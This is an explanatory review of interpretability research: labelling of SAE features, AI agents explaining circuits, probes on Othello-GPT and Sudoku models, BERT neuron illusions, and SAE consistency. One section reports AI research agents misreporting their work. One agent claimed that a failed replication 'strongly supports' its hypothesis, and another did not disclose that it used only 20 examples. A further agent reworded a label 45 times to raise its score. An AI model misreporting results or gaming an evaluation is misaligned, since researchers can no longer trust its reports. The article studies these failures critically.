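An early study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), compared experts with lay people rather than with AI systems. Participants saw images that strongly activated one part of a vision network, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Ten people with experience of such networks chose correctly 92% of the time when the example images were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate that part.

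In a second experiment, 10 experts and 13 lay people made choices about the same images. The researchers expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest advantage. The two photographs also came from opposite extremes of the activation range, which made the choice easier. Participants didn't have to say what the network was responding to, a task where expertise seems more likely to matter. Experts might think of explanations that lay people would not, or be too quick to accept a familiar one.

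### Labels from researchers, an AI agent and Delphi

Delphi is open-source software that uses a language model to label SAE features, then calculates detection and fuzzing scores for the labels. The paper behind it, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024), found that larger models tended to write higher-scoring labels, but labels from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human all scored about the same.

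Parkhamchuk and Payne got a different result in a project that began in autumn 2025. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of the language model Gemma 2 2B by hand and rejected 19. Seven of these were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the words the feature makes the model produce explained it better. Two were wrong; one described short substrings, but the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". The other three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words to describe a pattern the researchers described in 14.

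They then built an AI agent with the tools a researcher would use. It could write sentences designed to disprove its own hypothesis, look at texts that activate a feature only weakly, and raise a feature's activation artificially to see how the output changed. Interpretability researchers labelled features with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both the agent's and Delphi's labels and judged all three sets. The results cover 27 features:

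| Test | Researchers' labels | AI agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features on which these labels scored highest | 1 | 13 | 13 |

(For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and the texts into lists of numbers, and the label should lie closer to the texts that activate the feature.)

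The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. That exaggerates the gap, because 58% is the experts' detection score and the other two figures are averages over all three tests. The experts were 16 points behind Delphi on average and 27 points behind on detection.

### Worse labels or a worse test

One of the features responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's label mentioned only that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The researchers' label, which also included "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%.

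A judge who applied either label correctly would say yes to every text containing "so far". The longer label could lose points only on texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" without activating the feature. If the other test texts were random, as is usual, those phrases would be far too rare to explain a 38-point drop. The judge probably misapplied the longer label.

Parkhamchuk and Payne had asked the experts for labels that cover edge cases and weak activations, and they think the resulting qualifications often confused the judge. One expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, although it had worked in manual testing. Another, that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications, scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

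The breakdown by type of feature supports their reading. For five features, a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation. These should be the easiest to label correctly, yet the experts averaged 70.0% on them and Delphi 89.5%. Researchers with a full set of tools seem unlikely to have misunderstood such simple features so often. For the five features whose activations were spread over the most tokens, the gap was slightly smaller (17 points).

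The automated labels also had an advantage that had little to do with accuracy. The agent could see its scores while it worked, and in one case it reworded a label 45 times for a gain of two percentage points. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several labelling strategies and keeping whichever scored best. The same model wrote and judged the automated labels, so their phrasing may also have suited it.

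Still, the experts' labels may have been worse in some cases. The post reports no check by anyone outside the project, and the people who defend these labels also set the criteria for a good one. The nearly equal embedding scores are only weak evidence that the experts at least identified the right subject matter. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well labels fitted texts, the ratings correlated at only 0.32 with embedding scores, compared with 0.59 for detection scores and 0.69 for fuzzing scores.

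Paulo and colleagues found that a human's labels scored as well as a model's, which suggests that the instructions mattered more than who wrote the labels. Shortening the experts' labels and scoring them again would test this. If the shortened label "so far, thus far or to date" scored as well as Delphi's, the problem was the wording of the experts' original label.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also treat the experts' low scores as weak evidence that the features limit how well any label can score. But if the judge misapplied the experts' labels, those scores are little evidence about the features.

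Labels that describe a feature's effect on the output need a different test. Paulo and colleagues have the model write text with and without the feature's activation artificially raised, then measure how much more likely a judge finds the label after reading the altered text. In their study, features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to score slightly better on this test. It would have been a fairer test of the expert's label about applications.

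### How labels change with the model that writes them

Two AI systems can also write different labels for the same feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini label about 260 features in each of two language models. Both labelers saw the same ten texts for each feature, and Gemini Flash judged all the labels.

The researchers converted the labels into embeddings and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical labels. The two systems' labels for the same feature had an average similarity of 0.85 in one language model and 0.84 in the other. Rewordings of a single label had a similarity of about 0.95, so the two systems' labels differed in more than phrasing. The paper does not report the similarity between labels for unrelated features, so it is unclear how much more they differed.

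To see whether the scores depended on the labelling model, the team used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The agreement measure is 1 if every feature keeps its score when another model writes the label, 0.5 if scores vary equally within and between features, and near 0 if they vary far more within features than between them. For detection, it was 0.75 and 0.85 in the two language models. For fuzzing, it was only 0.30 and 0.13, with confidence intervals that included zero. A feature's fuzzing score under one labelling model therefore did not reliably predict its score under the other.

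The choice of texts affected detection scores more than the choice of labelling model did. When the team repeatedly drew ten texts at random from a feature's 100 strongest, the intraclass correlation for detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07, even though the labels varied less than they did between the two systems. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical labels, but their simulation scores, which measure how well a judge can predict the strength of each activation, ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A single comparison like the one for "so far" could therefore be partly luck, and the averages over 27 features are more reliable.

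Training a model specifically to write labels can change the labels substantially. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples, selected by its researchers. One feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, was about web development instructions, while the trained model's label was about the programming language Dart. The other feature's label changed from third-person singular verbs to the word "Hates" in film titles.

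The researchers then generated texts to fit each label. The texts for the Neuronpedia labels activated neither feature, but texts about Dart strongly activated the first. This method exposes overly broad labels, which a detection test with random texts can miss. The two examples were selected, so they show that such errors occur but not how common they are.

### An AI agent re-explains six circuits

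In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI agent would assign the same roles to the parts of a circuit as human experts had. They chose six published circuits. Two are for identifying indirect objects, one in GPT-2 small and one in a different model. The other four are for comparing years, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour and remembering which box contains what.

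The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 prompts. It studied one component at a time, using patching, attention patterns and the words the component's output favoured. After each round, it wrote several hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component. The researchers then had Claude group components with similar roles. For comparison, a "one-shot" version wrote its descriptions from a fixed set of results and could not run further experiments.

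The researchers measured agreement with the experts in three ways:

- how often GPT-5, as judge, matched the description of a component to its published role
- how often GPT-5 matched the description of a group to the published roles of the components in it
- how many components fell into the corresponding group when the AI's groups and the published groups were paired up as favourably as possible

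The agent and the one-shot version both did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human experts. Being able to design experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage.

The first two measures are easy to score well on, because the judge only has to pick from the roles published for that circuit. The circuit for comparing years has two roles, so random choices would be right half the time. The judge also ignores differences in detail. Wang and colleagues called head 9.9 in GPT-2 small a name mover, because it copies the right name to the output. In one run, the agent described the same job but added that the head works only for people and fails for companies. That is a substantial claim about when the head is active, but it doesn't affect the score on either measure.

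Some of the disagreements cast doubt on the published answers. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. That is probably far more often than a head that ignored position would, so the label has some basis. The earlier study also used indirect-object prompts, on which the head may behave more regularly. Whether the label is justified depends on how often a head must show a behaviour to be named after it, and the field has no agreed threshold.

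In the circuit for box contents, 40 heads had been described as "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it. Over 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object more than half the time. Five favoured a wrong object from the prompt over every other word in more than half the prompts. The description does not fit every head, though it may still fit what they do together.

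### Answers the AI systems already knew

An AI system can also match the experts by remembering their paper. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed most of the heads with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, though with mistakes. It described head 10.7 as lowering the score of the wrong name, but the 2022 paper found that it lowers the score of the right one.

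The agent's work gave little sign that Claude already knew the published findings. Claude did not mention recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the paper, and gave imperfect answers. For the box circuit, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it guessed a broadly similar algorithm from one example prompt, so a correct answer there might have depended little on the experiments.

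To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, the researchers corrupted it. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply. Memory alone cannot explain the performance, because if it did, Claude would have done equally well with pure noise. Before the fall, Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have recognised the real pattern, since the results were still 30% genuine at α = 0.7.

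### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their parameters should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the part of each head that determines where it attends, then separately the part that determines what it writes, and average the two effects to get a distance between every pair of heads.

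A silhouette score then shows whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. If *a* is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, for instance, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head would fit better elsewhere. The table shows the average scores for five of the six circuits.

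| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored at least as high as the AI systems' average on every circuit, and much higher on three of them. This is some of the best evidence that the experts' work was better, although extra time and a wider choice of experiments may explain their lead. The AI results varied a lot between runs, and the agent's best run beat the experts on three circuits. Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models might do better.

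The test covers only the grouping, so a group of name movers would get the same score whether the interpreter called them "name movers" or "comma detectors".

### A new role for a known head

Experts also revise each other's explanations. The indirect-object circuit contains two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers, and one hypothesis was that they protect the model from overconfidence. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied what head 10.7 does in ordinary text.

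"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small mainly stops the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the model has to finish a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. The name mover heads predict "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary" in the same way because the name is already in the prompt, even though it is the right answer.

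To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers replaced everything else the head does with averages. This changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output, so they say copy suppression explains 76.9% of that effect. They do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

The new role also affects how to interpret ablations of the circuit. If a researcher removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. Their reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads, so the drop in performance understates how much the name movers normally contribute.

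Expertise is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between the two accounts, because Arthur Conmy was an author of both papers. The second team studied ordinary text instead of one kind of prompt. The earlier description is still correct for the indirect-object task, but it does not describe well what the head does on other text.

This history creates a problem for any test that treats published roles as the right answers. For GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues used the 2022 description. For Pythia-160M, they listed both a negative name mover and a negative copy-suppression head, although both lower the score of the right name. An agent that described the negative name mover as copy suppression could lose a point for applying McDougall and colleagues' finding.

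### Rerunning studies by AI agents

AI agents can also carry out whole interpretability studies, which other researchers can check by rerunning the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator called MechEvalAgent that reads a study, reruns it and completes a checklist. They applied it to 30 studies. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten addressing open questions, and people wrote the rest.

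More than 90% of the studies failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. These figures include the human-written studies, which also had problems. One lacked the code for two experiments in the paper. The figures overstate the problems, because the evaluator ran three times and a failure in any run counted. Many of the failures were also coding errors that the research agent had fixed in its next step.

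Some failures did affect the conclusions. In a replication of the indirect-object study, the AI agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published conclusion. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the agent's circuit had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, which contradicts the agent's claim that the circuit was important.

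An undisclosed choice caused a milder problem in a study of acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples, which a reader could not have discovered from the report alone.

One of three human experts, who all co-wrote the paper, also checked each study using the same checklist. The experts agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of judgements, but much less often about what was wrong. They found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of those plus 51 others, so only 49% of all the failures were found by both. Some of MechEvalAgent's extra findings were matters of interpretation, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. The experts also caught an error that MechEvalAgent missed in a study of multilingual instructions, where a figure that supposedly covered the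 full task came from translation alone.

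## What researchers expected to find in Othello-GPT and BERT

Researchers' expectations can shape a finding before there are any results to interpret, because researchers have to decide which categories to look for and which data to examine. In 2022, one team reported that a network trained on the board game Othello stored the board in a nonlinear form. A year later, another team described the squares differently and found a linear form in the same network. In the language model BERT, neurons that seemed to stand for one clear concept in one collection of sentences seemed to stand for something else in another.

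### Probing for black and white

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so reconstructing the position from a list of moves takes some work.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, never a board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The team also trained a version without the games that open on square C5, which make up about a quarter of all possible games. Its error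 rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They used linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations, and nonlinear probes, which had an extra layer of neurons and could combine activations in more complicated ways. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

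The linear result is even worse than it looks. Slightly under half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong on about 27%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a tougher baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips, and it was wrong on 20%. Garg's own linear probe for colour, on the same model, was wrong on 25.5%.

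### Mine and theirs

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes expecting networks to store features as directions that a linear probe can read. The Othello result was evidence against this, unless the model stored simpler features from which the nonlinear probe computed the disc colours. While examining neurons, Nanda found one that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Since Black normally plays the odd moves and White the even ones, the neuron responded in both cases to an opponent's disc on D1 and a disc belonging to the player to move on E2.

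Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, theirs or empty, where "mine" refers to the player about to move. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer. (The 2023 paper reports accuracies, converted here to errors.)

| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
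|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Some arithmetic shows why the choice of categories matters so much. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If +1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the colour is the product *m* × *t*:

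| Owner (*m*) | Turn (*t*) | Colour (*m* × *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | Black (+1) | black (+1) |
| theirs (−1) | Black (+1) | white (−1) |
| mine (+1) | White (−1) | white (−1) |
| theirs (−1) | White (−1) | black (+1) |

A linear probe on *m* and *t* calculates *am* + *bt* + *k*, where *a*, *b* and *k* are fixed numbers, and outputs "black" if the result is positive. To get the two black rows right, it needs *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0. Adding these gives 2*k* > 0. For the two white rows, it needs −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *k* < 0, which add up to 2*k* < 0. No number *k* is both positive and negative, so no linear probe can read the colour from *m* and *t*, even though a linear probe can read *m* or *t* individually with perfect accuracy.

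A nonlinear probe can calculate *m* × *t*, because it equals |*m* + *t*| − 1 and two ReLU neurons can calculate |*m* + *t*|. Nanda suspects that the 2022 probe did something like this. If so, the nonlinearity was in the probe and not in how the model stored the board. Consistent with this explanation, a linear probe read the colours almost perfectly when Nanda trained it only on odd moves or only on even ones, which keeps *t* constant.

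Probing for colour also takes more data than probing for mine and theirs. With about 4,700 training positions per square, Garg's nonlinear probe for colour was still wrong on 10.8% of squares, while a linear probe for mine and theirs was wrong on 1.4%.

According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that Othello-GPT's underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of the 2022 paper, thought it was truly nonlinear. Wattenberg then co-wrote the 2023 paper. Nanda's expectation was a kind of bias, but it also gave him a reason to keep looking after a published result seemed to have settled the question.

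### Editing the board

Both teams also changed the activations to check that the model uses what the probes detect. Li and colleagues adjusted them step by step until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, versus 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, they averaged 0.06, versus 2.59.

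At each layer, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector, the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", instead of making the step-by-step adjustment. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

These experiments are strong evidence that the model uses its information about the board. They are much weaker evidence about whether it uses the categories "black" and "white" or "mine" and "theirs", because both pairs describe the same edit. If Black is about to move, turning a white disc black is the same as turning "theirs" into "mine". The linear edits give some support to "mine" and "theirs", because the same direction works whoever is about to move, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse after every turn.

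### Later work on the board model

Later studies have mostly confirmed that such models track the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

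That account is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about move 30, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board state. Editing the model's internal board state still changed its predictions late in the game, so it may use the board state alongside some shortcut. Separate directions for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" on each square may also not be the best description of how the model represents the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as separate concepts that combine, because a separate probe for every square ignores what the squares have in common.

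In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on how the researcher describes the board. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small sample of games with these labels, and checked whether it made the same prediction for two games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1, no better than one without that training, which scored 0.708. The models seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. When the team trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right.

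This result doesn't contradict the probe results, because a model can store the board without relying on it when it learns a new task. The models also differed from Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues report that the models' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% in the 2022 paper.

The training games matter as well. Li and colleagues trained a model on about 112,000 championship games, and even the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 9.4% of board squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study in which a model trained on championship games accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. In the paper's own experiments, on the model trained on random games, linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move. The probability the model gave to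 illegal moves stayed low but rose to 7.1% by move 58. A team studying only the championship model could easily have concluded that language models learn the board poorly.

### Cells and rows in Sudoku

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer that solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely. They first probed for the obvious category, the digit in each cell, but accuracy never rose above about 80%. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers.

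Those categories suit the task because, to know whether a 5 may go in an empty cell, the model only has to check whether the cell's row, column or box already contains a 5. A linear probe can combine those three facts, but they don't reveal whether the cell itself contains a 5, since the row, column and box could each contain a 5 in another cell. Probes for which digits were still possible in each cell were also perfect, so the problem was probing for the digit each cell contained, not dividing the grid into cells.

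When the researchers changed the activations to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. This suggests that the model uses these categories as well as storing them.

### One BERT neuron on three datasets

The Othello researchers chose their categories in advance, while the BERT researchers looked at sentences first and named whatever pattern they saw. The choice of sentences therefore had more influence on the BERT result.

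Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket. An interpreter with only one of these datasets would probably have been confident in their label for the neuron.

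To see how common this was, pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were the most activating ones or a random selection. Some sets came from random directions instead of single neurons.

| How the team chose the sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
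| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Cohen's kappa for whether a pattern existed is about 0.48 across all 87 sets, assuming that when two annotators disagreed, each was equally often the one who saw a pattern. The annotators also varied in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 per direction to 1.6, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came from an individual's "(overactive) imagination".

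Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the datasets. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of changing the dataset, because an annotator could list several patterns for one set of sentences. Neuron 221 is clearer evidence, since anyone can read its three groups of sentences and see that they have little in common.

### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two explanations besides annotator error. One is that each dataset covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from, so the four datasets occupy different regions of the space of possible activations. The sentences with the highest activations in each dataset therefore come from different regions too.

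The other explanation is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. If one question about a song activates a neuron strongly, other questions about songs probably will too, even if the neuron isn't specifically about music. The ten top sentences would then share a topic because their activations are close together. This would also explain why random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. In support of this, the team found that when annotators had seen a pattern, the top sentences more often resembled one another in much the same way as they resembled their nearest neighbours.

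Unusual sentences made the problem worse. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten activating sentences for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top places. But the illusion persisted without them.

Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers split each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce across all four, but most of the trends were specific to certain datasets.

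### Testing labels and probes on new data

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets, and more recent work on SAEs gives further reason to do so. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined five features from one SAE whose descriptions all concerned coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten new words that should activate it according to its description. They found that the descriptions were poorly suited to telling the features apart. McCann's study involved the same problem of shared labels, but this one tested it on the activations of real features. The test used new words, which is less demanding than using a new kind of text.

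The training dataset can also affect which features there are to label. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. For one model, these SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on text generated to match the model's own output, but 22% when trained on a set of instructions. For a smaller model, both figures were about 71%, so the effect is not consistent.

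A change of dataset can strengthen a finding too. Garg re-examined the claim that language models have a direction for whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, a baseline that used only the statements' letters and words, without access to the model, was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe's success on those statements is weak evidence for the claim. When the baseline and the published probes were trained only on the number statements and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, the baseline was right 49% of the time and the probes 97%. This suggests that the probes detect more than the wording of the statements they were trained on.

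### Wrong findings and awkward vocabularies

The main finding of Li and colleagues, that the model keeps track of the board and uses that information, still holds when the pieces are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of by colour. Colour was an awkward way to describe what they found, but anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels without losing information. Linear probes do read the colours badly. The researchers' mistake was to conclude from this that the model's representation of the board as a whole was nonlinear.

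No such translation exists for the labels of neuron 221. The label "questions about songs" is accurate for the Quora questions that activate the neuron most, but it is wrong as a general account of the neuron. A general label would also have to cover the dates and the business cards, and nobody has offered one.

An awkward vocabulary can still lead to a wrong finding if the researcher stops after a probe fails. If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes for colour, they would have had little evidence that Othello-GPT represented the board. The 80% accuracy on Sudoku cells could likewise have been taken to mean that the model represented the grid only roughly. A failed probe is evidence against one description of the information, which may be easy to read under another.

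Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance. For Othello-GPT, there are practical reasons to prefer "mine" and "theirs". These labels allow a simpler probe that needs fewer training examples, and they let researchers edit the board with the same direction on every turn.

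## Different tools applied to the same model

Two interpreters who ask the same question about the same model may still use different tools, or the same tool with a different random initialization. In one experiment, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random initialization shared 30% of their features. Other SAEs have agreed much more closely, and the features that don't recur seem to matter less to the model's predictions. But agreement between runs does not show that the tool found something the model learned, because SAEs also produce readable features from networks with random parameters.

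### Why a new random start changes the dictionary

An SAE has two parts: an encoder, which turns a model's activations into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from that list. All the numbers in both parts start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activations + α × penalty for active features

where α sets the weight of the penalty. TopK SAEs, a common type, instead keep the *k* strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero.

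Training improves an SAE's dictionary in small steps until no further step helps, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries that work about equally well. Suppose a model arranges the months in a circle. One SAE might learn three features centred on January, May and September, and another might learn three centred on March, July and November. Either set can rebuild all twelve months, but the two dictionaries would have no feature in common.

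### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random initialization. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so the researchers matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match).

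Each feature was matched to a partner in the other SAE twice, once by its encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and once by its decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the rebuilt activations. A feature counted as shared if both matches gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

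Many unmatched features looked sensible. In one SAE, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to single characters or short strings inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. An interpreter with only the second SAE might never have reported a feature for those citations.

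The 30% figure depends on how the SAEs are set up and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training. They also cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of features recurred in smaller SAEs of a different type.

### A case for consistent dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers can make SAE dictionaries much more consistent and should routinely report how consistent they are. Without consistency, every new SAE needs new labels, and nobody can check a circuit built from features that another run doesn't contain.

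Their measure, the PW-MCC, also pairs features one to one, but it averages the cosines of the decoder vectors instead of counting the pairs above a cut-off. The same average can correspond to very different shares, as in these three invented comparisons of four-feature dictionaries:

| Cosines of the four pairs | PW-MCC | Share of pairs at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.66, 0.57 | 0.80 | 50% |
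| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.26 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 0.84, 0.82, 0.78, 0.76 | 0.80 | 100% |

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC (the average cosine similarity between matched features) of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M. The difference in measures can't fully explain the contrast with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because if only 30% of matched pairs had a cosine of 0.7 or more, the average could be at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. In one pair of SAEs, 83% of matched features had a cosine above 0.58, so these dictionaries do seem to be more alike than Paulo and Belrose's.

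Differences in setup could explain most of the gap without either paper being wrong. Song and colleagues used a smaller model than Llama and a dictionary one-eighth the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found more overlap with smaller models and smaller dictionaries. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. Their 0.80 is therefore what a researcher can achieve by aiming for consistency, and an interpreter who downloads an SAE tuned for something else may get less.

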